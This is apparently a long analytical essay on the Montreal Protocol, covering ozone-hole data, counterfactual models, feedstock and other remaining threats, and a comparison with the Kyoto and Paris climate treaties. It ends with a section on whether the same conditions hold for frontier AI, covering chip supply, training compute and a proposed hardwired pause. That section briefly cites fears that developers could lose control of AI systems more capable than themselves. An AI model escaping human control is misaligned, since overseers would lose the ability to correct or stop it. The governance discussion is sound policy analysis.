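The treaty deserves most of the credit for the fall in counted production. Some countries would have acted without it, as the United States had done with aerosols, and electronics companies stopped using CFC-113 ahead of the deadlines. But national laws could not have stopped producers elsewhere from taking over the market, and China and India closed their CFC plants under agreements with the Multilateral Fund.

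Chlorine has fallen far more slowly. Stephen Montzka of NOAA told NASA (2025) that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, "relative to pre-ozone-hole levels", meaning that about a third of the excess has gone. At that pace, the rest would take another 50 years to go, until about 2075. The decline is slow because CFCs have long lifetimes, which no treaty could have done much about, and because they leak from old equipment. The decline is easy to attribute to cuts in production, because concentrations could not have fallen if factories had kept making CFCs at the old rate.

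### Two very different ozone holes

Scientists count an area as part of the ozone hole when it has less than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead. The last two seasons differed greatly. The 2025 figures below come from NASA, and the 2026 figures come from Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026), which reports results NASA and NOAA released that November.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
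|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October (million km²) | 18.7 | 25 |
| Largest area on one day (million km²) | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Lowest ozone over the South Pole (Dobson units) | 147 | 105 |
| Rank by average area | fifth smallest since 1992 | seventh largest in 48 years |

The average area of the ozone hole grew by a third in one year because of the weather, even though chlorine probably fell by about 1 per cent. Large waves normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex, warming the air inside it and breaking up the clouds on which chlorine becomes active. The vortex was weak in August 2025, but in August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak, so the vortex stayed wide and cold.

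Lower chlorine levels still made the 2026 hole smaller. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million km²) larger with the chemicals at their 2000 peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). That is less than the 6.3 million km² by which the average area grew between the two years. A quarter of a century of falling chlorine therefore had a smaller effect than one change in the weather, so the size of the hole in a single year does not prove recovery or failure.

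Other measures of a single season have the same problem. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports the mass of missing ozone, which reflects the hole's depth as well as its area. In 2025 this peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, but the weather that shrank the hole also reduced the missing mass. Newman regards the fact that the hole has formed later in recent years as a sign of healing, but WMO found that ozone loss in 2025 was fastest at the start of September, much earlier than in previous years.

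### The fingerprint of recovery

To distinguish recovery from the effects of weather, scientists need a longer record and a more distinctive signal than the size of the hole. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses a method from climate science for identifying human influence on temperature.

Falling chlorine should raise ozone most at the altitudes and in the months where chlorine had done the most damage. To find the expected pattern, the team used sets of model runs with the same decline in ozone-depleting substances but different weather. Averaging the runs cancels out most of the weather and leaves a map of expected ozone change by month and height, called the "fingerprint". The differences between runs show what patterns weather can produce by chance.

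The researchers then measured how closely satellite observations since 2005 matched the fingerprint. By 2018 the match was too close to be explained by chance, at 95 per cent confidence. A run of warm springs could shrink the hole for several years, but it is very unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern across months and altitudes. The test relies on the models to simulate natural variation realistically. It shows only that recovery has begun in the Antarctic, and most of the lost ozone has yet to return.

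Outside the polar regions, the recovery is harder to detect because less ozone was lost there. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of an annual climate report, describes a slow recovery since about 2000, with year-to-year swings that have little to do with chlorine. In 2025, much of the Northern Hemisphere had up to 30 Dobson units less ozone than the 1998–2008 average, while parts of the Southern Hemisphere had up to 60 more. Winds had carried less ozone than usual towards the North Pole and more towards the South Pole.

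Chlorine has a clearer influence at about 42 km, where winds matter less. But greenhouse gases also affect ozone there by cooling the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, so the treaty accounts for only part of the increase at that height. Steinbrecht and colleagues also note that recent observations are at the low end of the simulated range, and that the simulations may include too little chlorine.

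Average ozone between 35° and 60° north is still 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 level, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Portuguese-language account of the WMO bulletin. The same article reports that yearly ultraviolet doses in Europe have risen by up to 20 per cent since 1995, with about four-fifths of the increase due to reduced cloud cover. Ultraviolet at the ground is therefore a poor measure of the treaty's success, even though the treaty was meant to reduce it.

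### When the ozone layer should recover

Recovery usually means a return to 1980 ozone levels. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists expect this by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world, if current policies continue. Antarctica comes last because its cold clouds let even a moderate amount of chlorine destroy a lot of ozone.

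These dates come from the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment. The panel has since published the Executive Summary of its next assessment, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Antarctic ozone hole may take longer to recover than expected. In 2025, NASA gave a recovery date in the late 2060s, while The Pulse of NH reported a year later that researchers expected recovery by the 2070s.

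### The world avoided

To estimate the harm the treaty prevented, researchers run a model of the atmosphere twice. One run uses the real history of emissions and the controls now in force. In the other, nobody ever controls CFCs and their use keeps growing. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two runs, so it depends on how fast CFC use grows in the uncontrolled run.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero, because the air there had become cold enough for the chemical reactions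 that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the 3 per cent. Suppose the air holds 100 units of a CFC that lasts 50 years, and another 6 units escape into it each year, which is roughly where CFC-11 stood in the late 1980s. The one-box model described earlier gives the amount in the air under different assumptions.

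| Emissions from then on | In the air after 30 years | In the air after 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 55 | 20 |
| Fall by half at once | 123 | 140 |
| Stay level | 190 | 260 |
| Grow by 1% a year | 215 | 424 |
| Grow by 3% a year | 282 | 1,284 |

With 3 per cent growth, the result is about one and a half times the result with no growth after 30 years, and almost five times after 80. Claims about the damage the world would already have suffered are therefore fairly reliable, but claims about 2065 or 2100 depend largely on the assumed growth rate. Some harm is certain under any of these assumptions, because even constant emissions would nearly triple the amount in the air.

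The table also supports EPA's warning that a 50 percent cut would not stop the build-up. Most of the long-term benefit comes from the phase-outs the parties agreed to in London and Copenhagen.

Emissions growth of three per cent a year was a reasonable forecast in 1987, in line with what DuPont's own scientists expected. It is much less reasonable over eighty years, because emissions would grow more than tenfold and governments would have had to do nothing while ozone disappeared over their own cities. The uncontrolled run shows what CFCs can do, but it is a poor guess at what would have happened if the talks in Montreal had failed. More likely, countries would have acted later and less consistently. The treaty's own contribution is the difference between that outcome and what actually happened, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

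### Skin cancer, plants and the climate

This problem also affects the health estimates. In the best-known one, *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020), EPA calculated that the treaty and its later revisions will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cases of cataract among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Advocates still cite this estimate, for example in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

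These totals cover more than two centuries of births in one country, and many of those people will live in the decades when the uncontrolled scenario is most extreme. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, but the model cannot predict how much people would have protected themselves. If sunburn took half the time it does now, many would have covered up or stayed indoors, which would have meant fewer cancers but would itself have been a considerable loss.

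Controlling CFCs also limited warming, because CFCs trap heat. In 2021, Young and colleagues linked models of ozone, climate and plant growth to include a second effect. Ultraviolet radiation damages plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. Parker and Young explain the results in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*. In the simulation without CFC controls, average ultraviolet rises to 4.5 times today's level late in the century. By the 2050s, plants absorb half as much carbon as in the simulation with controls, and by 2100 they absorb less than 15 per cent as much. Plants and soils eventually hold 30 per cent less carbon, and the air contains 30 per cent more carbon dioxide.

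The extra carbon dioxide adds 0.8 °C of warming by the end of the century, and the CFCs themselves add 1.7 °C, for a total of 2.5 °C. The 0.8 °C is less certain than the 1.7 °C, though writers often quote only the total. Physicists can calculate the warming from a given amount of CFCs with some confidence, so the 1.7 °C depends mainly on the assumed growth in CFCs. The 0.8 °C depends on that growth too, because plants would suffer enough damage only if ozone collapsed, but it also requires a guess about how forests and crops would respond to far more ultraviolet than they receive now. Neither figure includes the warming avoided by the later controls on HFCs.

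### Leaks from chemical factories

The treaty exempts feedstock because its drafters assumed that almost none would escape. The standard estimate was that 0.5 per cent of production would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong. Reported use of ozone-depleting feedstock rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's (2026) summary. Part of the demand results from the treaty's success, because companies use carbon tetrachloride and other controlled chemicals to make the newest refrigerants.

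IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* projects that, if nothing changes, emissions will average 3.6 per cent of feedstock production from 2024 to 2100. At that rate, producing a million tonnes of feedstock a year would release 36,000 tonnes annually, compared with 5,000 under the old assumption. The illegal CFC-11 production of the 2010s, which caused far more alarm, raised emissions by about 13,000 tonnes a year.

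The team estimates that these leaks would delay ozone recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Down To Earth puts the resulting recovery date at about 2073, which is much more than 7 years after the official date of 2040 for the same region. The likely reason is that the study tracks when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels, which takes longer than the return of ozone because greenhouse gases help ozone recover. The delay is therefore safer to quote than the date.

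This is probably the easiest remaining threat to reduce. The leaks come from a limited number of chemical plants and the shipments between them, and the owners can fit better seals or burn the waste gas. Governments have so far had little reason to require this because of the exemption.

### Old equipment and foam

The limits also don't cover the banks of CFCs in old equipment and foam. At the leak rate assumed earlier, the CFC-11 bank would still hold about 790 thousand tonnes in 2026, not counting what illegal producers added. Official recovery dates already allow for leaks from known banks, so these leaks will not delay recovery beyond those dates, but capturing and destroying the gas would bring recovery forward. A technician can easily pump the gas out of a refrigerator. Recovering it from building insulation is much harder, because someone would have to separate the foam from the rubble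 of each demolished building.

### Nitrous oxide and short-lived chlorine

Nitrous oxide comes mainly from soils, and most human emissions come from fertiliser and manure. In the stratosphere, some of it turns into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, as Crutzen described before anyone suspected CFCs. Ravishankara, Daniel and Portmann (2009), in *Nitrous Oxide (N₂O)*, calculated its ozone-depletion potential (ODP) as only 0.017. But human activity releases roughly 11 million tonnes a year, or about 190,000 ODP-tonnes, more than three times the world's CFC-11 emissions in 2019.

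No treaty could phase out nitrous oxide the way the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, because farmers cannot grow enough food without nitrogen. Farmers could waste less nitrogen, but Lesotho's withdrawn request in Bangkok shows that the parties are far from addressing nitrous oxide.

The treaty does not control some chlorine gases that break down within months, because chemists once assumed that too little of them would reach the stratosphere to matter. The main such gas is dichloromethane, a solvent and paint stripper whose use has grown quickly in Asia. Short-lived gases supplied about 4 per cent of the chlorine entering the stratosphere in 2020, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), and their share rises as CFCs decline. A factory's location also matters more than it does for CFCs, because strong updraughts over tropical Asia can carry the gas upwards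 before it breaks down.

### Rockets, satellites and smoke

Rockets are the only human source that releases exhaust directly into the ozone layer. Solid fuel gives off chlorine, and kerosene leaves soot that warms the surrounding air. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell et al., 2025) models an ambitious scenario with 2,040 launches a year. In that scenario, average ozone falls by about 0.3 per cent worldwide, and spring ozone over Antarctica falls by about 4 per cent. The worldwide loss is small compared with the damage from CFCs, but not compared with the 2 per cent of ozone still missing over the northern mid-latitudes. It depends heavily on the choice of fuel, which companies can still change.

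Satellites burn up when they fall back to Earth, and their aluminium turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry* that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of these particles, and that planned constellations could produce 360 tonnes a year. The particles could give chlorine a surface to react on, as polar clouds do. Nobody yet knows how much ozone they would destroy, because they may take decades to sink to the altitudes where most of the ozone is.

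Wildfire smoke has already caused a measurable loss of ozone. Steinbrecht and colleagues attribute low ozone in the southern lower stratosphere from 2020 to 2023 to the Australian fires of 2020, the Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022 and other events. Solomon and colleagues (2023) attribute the fires' effect to hydrogen chloride dissolving readily in smoke particles, which lets the chlorine react at temperatures too warm for polar clouds to form. They estimate the loss over the southern mid-latitudes at 3 to 5 per cent in 2020. A warmer climate will probably bring more such fires. But smoke destroys ozone mainly by activating existing chlorine, most of it from CFCs, so a fire of the same size should destroy less ozone in 2060 than it did in 2020.

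## Why the ozone treaty worked and climate treaties did less

Ozone over Antarctica has begun to recover, while greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Accounts of the ozone treaty often credit many causes. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), for example, attributes the recovery to scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what the climate treaties lacked.

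Writers have proposed several testable explanations for the treaties' different results. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the fate of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols depended mainly on the United States, which based its decisions on each treaty's costs and benefits to Americans. Barrett agrees that costs and benefits mattered but puts more weight on trade restrictions and enforcement. Benedick stressed diplomacy, Haas a network of scientists, and Parson official assessments. Others credit the chemical companies or American leadership.

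| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | The same country pushes for one treaty and resists another, depending on what it stands to gain |
| Treaty design and diplomacy | Countries change course when a treaty offers them penalties, money or a better bargain |
| Expert assessment | Agreement among scientists also leads to controls on other problems |
| Business interests | Controls come fastest where companies can live with or profit from the replacement |
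| American leadership | Treaties succeed when the United States leads and struggle when it does not |

The first prediction fits the evidence well. The United States pushed for controls on CFCs but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, while Britain resisted CFC controls and championed Kyoto. A country's general attitude to the environment cannot explain why it took opposite positions on the two issues.

### The American estimate of 1988

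The best evidence for Sunstein's view is EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which compared the Montreal Protocol with a case in which only the United States made the same cuts. The monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only Americans. The forecasts of ozone loss are the ones Sunstein gives alongside EPA's figures.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
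|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

In the ten-country example used earlier to explain the trade bans, joining cost a country 3 and brought it a benefit of only 1, so no country wanted to act alone. But the United States used so many CFCs, and had so many people at risk of skin cancer, that cutting its use would have brought Americans benefits worth about 65 times the cost even if no other country followed.

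The United States also had good reason to want a treaty. Cuts by other countries were worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans, at no extra cost to them. Without those cuts, growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing. By these figures, the benefit to Americans far exceeded the few billion dollars that donors pledged to the Multilateral Fund.

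Sunstein concludes that ozone depletion was not a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the free-rider problem. The table does not quite prove this for the United States, because it omits the case in which the United States free rides, making no cuts while every other country does. But free riding would have been the better choice only if American cuts were worth over 98 per cent less when other countries were cutting too, which is hard to believe.

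### What the estimate assumes

The EPA assumed that CFC use would grow until 2050 and then level off. It expected uncontrolled use to cause about 178 million additional skin cancers and 3.7 million additional deaths among Americans born before 2075. It valued each avoided death at $3 million and discounted future benefits by 2 per cent a year.

Avoided cancers make up about 98 per cent of the benefits. The other benefits that EPA could price, including fewer cataracts, less damage to crops, fish and plastics, and less flooding of ports, came to at most about $62 billion. Those alone would have covered the cost, though EPA considered its environmental estimates much less certain than its health estimates.

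The discount rate matters most because many of the deaths are far in the future. At a rate of 2 per cent, preventing a death a hundred years from now is worth about $414,000 today, compared with about $8,800 at 6 per cent. Even at the higher rate, EPA found that the avoided cancer deaths were worth about 12 times the cost of the treaty.

The cost figure was based on the optimistic assumption that companies would quickly adopt ways to reduce their use of CFCs. In EPA's pessimistic scenario, which Hammitt found closer to the truth, costs were nearly three times as high. Even at three times the cost, if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained more than 20 times what it spent.

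An estimate for the whole world is much less favorable. Sunstein, using a 1997 Canadian study, puts the benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of roughly five to one. The estimate includes 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of EPA's figure for the United States. Much of the difference is probably because the estimate stops at 2060, while EPA forecast the worst damage after that year. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates put it well above the cost.

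### Did the numbers drive the decision?

EPA published its analysis in August 1988, almost a year after the treaty was signed in Montreal and four months after Reagan ratified it, so the analysis cannot have influenced either decision. The estimate by the Council of Economic Advisers could have. On 15 May 1987, a month before Reagan made up his mind, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) reported the council's estimate that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would bring $1,328 billion in benefits and cost at most $13 billion. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role.

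By May 1987, however, American negotiators had been asking for a 95 per cent cut for five months, so the economists helped a strong position survive inside the administration but did not create it. The costs and benefits don't explain why the Americans asked for so much, either. In EPA's later analysis, a worldwide freeze, close to what the Europeans wanted, delivered 93 per cent of the treaty's benefits for a third of the cost. Deeper cuts were still worth making, but they added far less benefit.

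Britain is harder for Sunstein's theory to explain. Most Britons were also vulnerable to skin cancer, so a British study like EPA's would probably have favoured controls, but the government protected ICI's exports. Sunstein allows that European governments may have misjudged their interests, and says the costs and benefits they perceived are what matter. But if a government's actions are the only evidence of what it perceived, nothing it did could disprove the theory. It explains more when combined with business interests. American producers had accepted international limits by 1986, so a policy that was good for the country faced less opposition.

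EPA's analysis shows one way limits could benefit producers. If the government gave out production quotas, scarcity would raise the price of the remaining CFCs and transfer $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from customers to producers by 2000. EPA also warned that producers might delay substitutes to keep collecting the higher price.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

If the main countries gained from cutting CFC emissions on their own, the treaty may only have formalized cuts they already planned. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested this idea with data on CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In the paper's theory, each government chooses its cuts based only on its own interest and takes other countries' cuts as given. The theory predicts that richer countries will cut more because they can afford more protection from ultraviolet radiation.

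One study compared countries' cuts with national income and two measures of how much each country was likely to value ozone. Cuts rose almost in a straight line with income. A working-paper version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that the three variables explain most of the differences between countries. The study concluded that the cuts were consistent with governments acting without cooperation.

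"Consistent with" is a weak claim here. The treaty required cuts from rich countries and let poor ones wait, so governments preparing to comply would have produced much the same pattern. The study also covers only the early cuts, before the phase-out and before China or India had joined.

The data are a more serious problem. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates the compilers had used to fill gaps, and that they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. The gap-filling method also seems to have created part of the link with income. If a compiler guesses a poor country's cut from its income, income will later appear to explain the cut. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP data, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

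Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that their figures, from the World Resources Institute, were the ones policymakers had at the time, and that changes in stocks might distort the UNEP data for large producers. The first point is reasonable when applied to what a government believed about other countries, but much less convincing when applied to its own cuts, which Murdoch and Sandler were trying to explain.

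Two other statistical studies add a little evidence. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, modelled CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, examined countries' decisions to ratify and rejected free riding as an explanation for them. That result doesn't settle whether the treaty caused the cuts, because a country that plans to cut anyway loses nothing by ratifying.

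The history of American policy is better evidence. Sunstein writes that the United States had essentially complied with the Protocol before it existed. But the treaty measured cuts from 1986, so the 1978 aerosol ban did not count towards them. EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, but the proposal failed. For six years the United States passed up unilateral cuts that looked enormously profitable on paper, and it acted only when a treaty offered to bind its competitors too. The treaty's effect is easier to see in the surge of patents on substitutes and in the Chinese and Indian CFC plants that closed in return for payment.

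### Kyoto and Paris

Kyoto required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. *A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky 2011) had already described these as the two basic designs for a climate treaty, top-down and bottom-up.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
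| Producers | A small part of the chemical industry; DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity | Emitters in every country and almost every industry | As for Kyoto |
| Role in the economy | Cooling, foam, cleaning and sprays; sales of about $3 billion a year | Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy | As for Kyoto |
| Substitutes | Undeveloped in 1987, available for most uses within a decade | Few that could compete on price in 1997 | Cheap for much electricity and many cars, scarce for cement, steel and farming |
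| Costs | About $21 billion for the United States up to 2075 | Greater than the benefits for the United States, in influential forecasts | Depend on the target each country chooses |
| Timing of harm | Antarctic loss already measured; most cancers decades away | Mostly in the future | Already visible, with worse expected |
| Trade measures | Bans on trade with non-parties | None | None |
| Funding | A fund that pays agreed extra costs | Carbon credits for projects in developing countries | Aid from industrial countries, with no fixed shares |
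| Exit | Allowed, but at the price of trade with members; nobody has left | The United States never ratified | The United States left in January 2026 |

The largest difference is that many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated this difference, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. The first point is clearly right. To limit CFC-113, a government had to deal mainly with electronics companies, but to limit carbon dioxide, it has to deal with everyone who drives, heats a house or makes steel.

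The second objection may be right about what governments should do, but it does not refute Sunstein's claim about what they did. Influential forecasts predicted that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, although some studies from the Clinton administration found low costs. China had no obligation to cut emissions. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the total benefits to all countries should exceed the costs if they made the cuts as cheaply as possible. The treaty could therefore benefit the world as a whole while leaving the United States, whose participation mattered most, worse off.

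Two US Senate votes show how different the politics of ozone and climate were. In 1987 senators voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for a freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent and their eventual elimination. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. American negotiators still accepted Kyoto five months later, which the Foreign Service Journal (2010) counts as a failed attempt to make domestic policy through international talks. For ozone, Congress had given EPA the power to regulate in 1977, before the treaty was negotiated.

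### Could a better design have saved Kyoto?

According to World Economics' *Scott Barrett*, Barrett has called Kyoto an example of how not to construct a treaty, partly because negotiators began with short-term targets. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions, and adding them would have been difficult because almost all traded goods are made or transported using fossil fuel. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a far smaller version of this problem with products made using CFCs, and they gave up and dropped the ban on those products.

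The two treaties' designs differed partly because the problems did. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett modeled countries that can't be forced to keep their promises and proved that the number that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. The limit is below three countries for some problems and at least 200 for others.

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows what happens when leaving a treaty has few consequences. The United States notified the UN on 27 January 2025, in a document cited in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026), and was out a year later. The agreement gave other parties no way to restrict its trade in response. Yet the same government has stayed in the Kigali Amendment, which also protects the climate. It may have stayed because companies that sell the newer refrigerants want the amendment, because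 Congress has written HFC cuts into law, or because countries outside the amendment face a trade ban from 2033.

The comparison weakens explanations based on expertise. Climate scientists have had regular international assessments since 1990 and agree about the main cause of warming, but emissions rose anyway. The comparison also complicates explanations based on American leadership. Di Gregorio (2024) finds that even the Reagan administration, which led on ozone, reached a very different outcome in its environmental relations with Canada. Its leadership varied with the issue, as we would expect if leadership depended on interests.

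### Learning from one success

DeSombre called the treaty both "particularly remarkable" and "remarkably particular". She thought the ozone problem was unusually easy in three respects. Scientists could resolve the uncertainty sooner than they are likely to for other problems. Governments could fairly easily align producers' interests with a phase-out, because the companies that made CFCs also led in developing substitutes. And the chemicals were specific and man-made, and had a limited range of uses.

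This is a good warning against copying the treaty's provisions and expecting the same result. But even an easy problem requires governments to act, and in Vienna in 1985 they agreed on no limits for the same chemicals. DeSombre herself points out that nobody had yet seen environmental damage from ozone loss and that there was no obvious substitute.

Nearly everything that could help a treaty was present in the ozone case, so its success cannot show which factors mattered. Comparing it with Kyoto doesn't isolate them either, because the two cases differ in at least eight ways. Writers also study the ozone treaty because it succeeded, and are tempted to credit whatever they find in it. DeSombre, for example, praises the method of agreeing a general convention first and adding binding protocols later. But governments used the same method for the less successful climate treaties, agreeing a framework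 convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

Comparing chemicals within the Montreal Protocol is more useful than comparing it with climate treaties, because the treaty's design and most of its members stay the same. Methyl bromide and CFC-113 had the same panels, the same voting rules and the same American government behind them. Electronics companies dropped CFC-113 early because they had a replacement they could afford, while American growers, who lacked one, relied on exemptions for methyl bromide for years.

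### Which conditions mattered most

A complete phase-out therefore seems to require affordable replacements, or a good prospect of them. The replacements did not have to exist when governments signed, because binding limits helped to produce them. It also seems necessary that countries able to wreck the treaty gain from it, or receive enough money to cover their losses. The United States rejected Kyoto when it expected to lose from it, and China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until rich countries offered to pay.

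The ozone hole and the fear of skin cancer helped, but governments can agree to cuts without such a vivid danger. In Kigali they agreed to cut HFCs, which don't cause cancer and whose harm is as gradual as that of carbon dioxide. Most developing countries have yet to make those cuts, so this shows only what governments will sign. Expert panels also helped, chiefly by telling governments when they could tighten the limits, but they could not make farmers or oil companies welcome their findings.

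The evidence cannot show how much the trade bans and the Multilateral Fund each contributed, because most developing countries joined when both were in place. Nor can it show whether companies would have changed their position without the earlier threat of regulation. The United States led on the ozone treaty when it expected to gain a hundred times what it spent, so nobody knows whether it would have led for a smaller gain, or whether another country could have taken its place.

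## Whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People who want an international agreement on it fear that criminals or armies could use these systems to attack computer networks or design weapons, and that developers could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. They also fear that if AI takes over AI research, both dangers could grow faster than anyone can respond. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

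Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. They then run the finished model for users, a step called inference. Both steps need computing power, or compute, which specialised chips supply. Most proposals would restrict training, because that is how developers make more capable systems.

### Who compares AI with ozone

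In 2025 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, interviewed Susan Solomon for *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. She said the treaty succeeded because the ozone problem was personal, perceptible and practical. People feared skin cancer, scientists could show the ozone loss, and other chemicals could replace the ones that caused it. The Center's *From Ozone to AI* presents these "three Ps" as proof that no technology's path is inevitable.

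When her hosts suggested a Montreal Protocol for AI, Solomon replied that "there may be a big difference". She doubted that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans had not given up spray cans, and she thought most people did not understand AI well enough to demand change. Chemical companies had little to lose by replacing CFCs, but AI companies expect to make enormous amounts of money.

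The Your Undivided Attention episode page is also wrong to say that 198 countries came together in Montreal in 1987, since most of them joined later. The error makes the precedent look more miraculous and less useful than it is, because an AI agreement could also start with a small group of countries.

Others think the comparison misleads. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Dlal praised the treaty on its anniversary as a great example of cooperation. A commenter objected that ozone was a poor guide to AI because it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants involved and very easy substitution. One reply was that governments still had to cooperate. Another was that AI is concentrated too, since the few leading laboratories are in one country and could fairly easily pause for a while.

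Substitution was harder than the objection implies, since most of the research on CFC substitutes came after the treaty. But the industry was indeed small and its product dispensable. The reply about laboratories is weaker than it looks, because a pause in one country would leave China's developers free to continue.

### Few producers

Solomon recalled "maybe a dozen" companies making CFCs. The AI supply chain is even narrower at one point, because only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on Zeiss of Germany alone for the mirrors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday therefore argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint) that a few governments could control the supply of new chips. China has tried to build its own complete supply chain but still needs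 foreign components.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimated in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He also said that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

However, the number of chips needed will fall as researchers find more efficient ways to train. The table shows how many chips it would take to repeat a training run that now needs 100,000, in the same time, at three hypothetical rates of improvement.

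| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 times | 3,100 | 100 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2 |

These runs would only produce models that match today's best, and progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But the table shows why Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers algorithms a harder problem than chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that governments can hardly monitor research on algorithms, and that better algorithms make every chip they miss more powerful. Export controls have already pushed Chinese companies to work on algorithms. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that they had turned to algorithms and engineering to make up for their shortage of chips.

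Finished models spread more easily still. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Lawfare. Closing the CFC factories eventually ended the supply because refrigerator makers had to keep buying the chemicals, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely. So although AI has few producers of advanced chips and fairly few frontier developers, no government can cut off the supply of models already released.

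### A chip that runs AI but cannot train it

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody was training frontier models on them, and retire them as the inference-only chips arrived. People could keep using AI, but developers would have no practical way to train better models.

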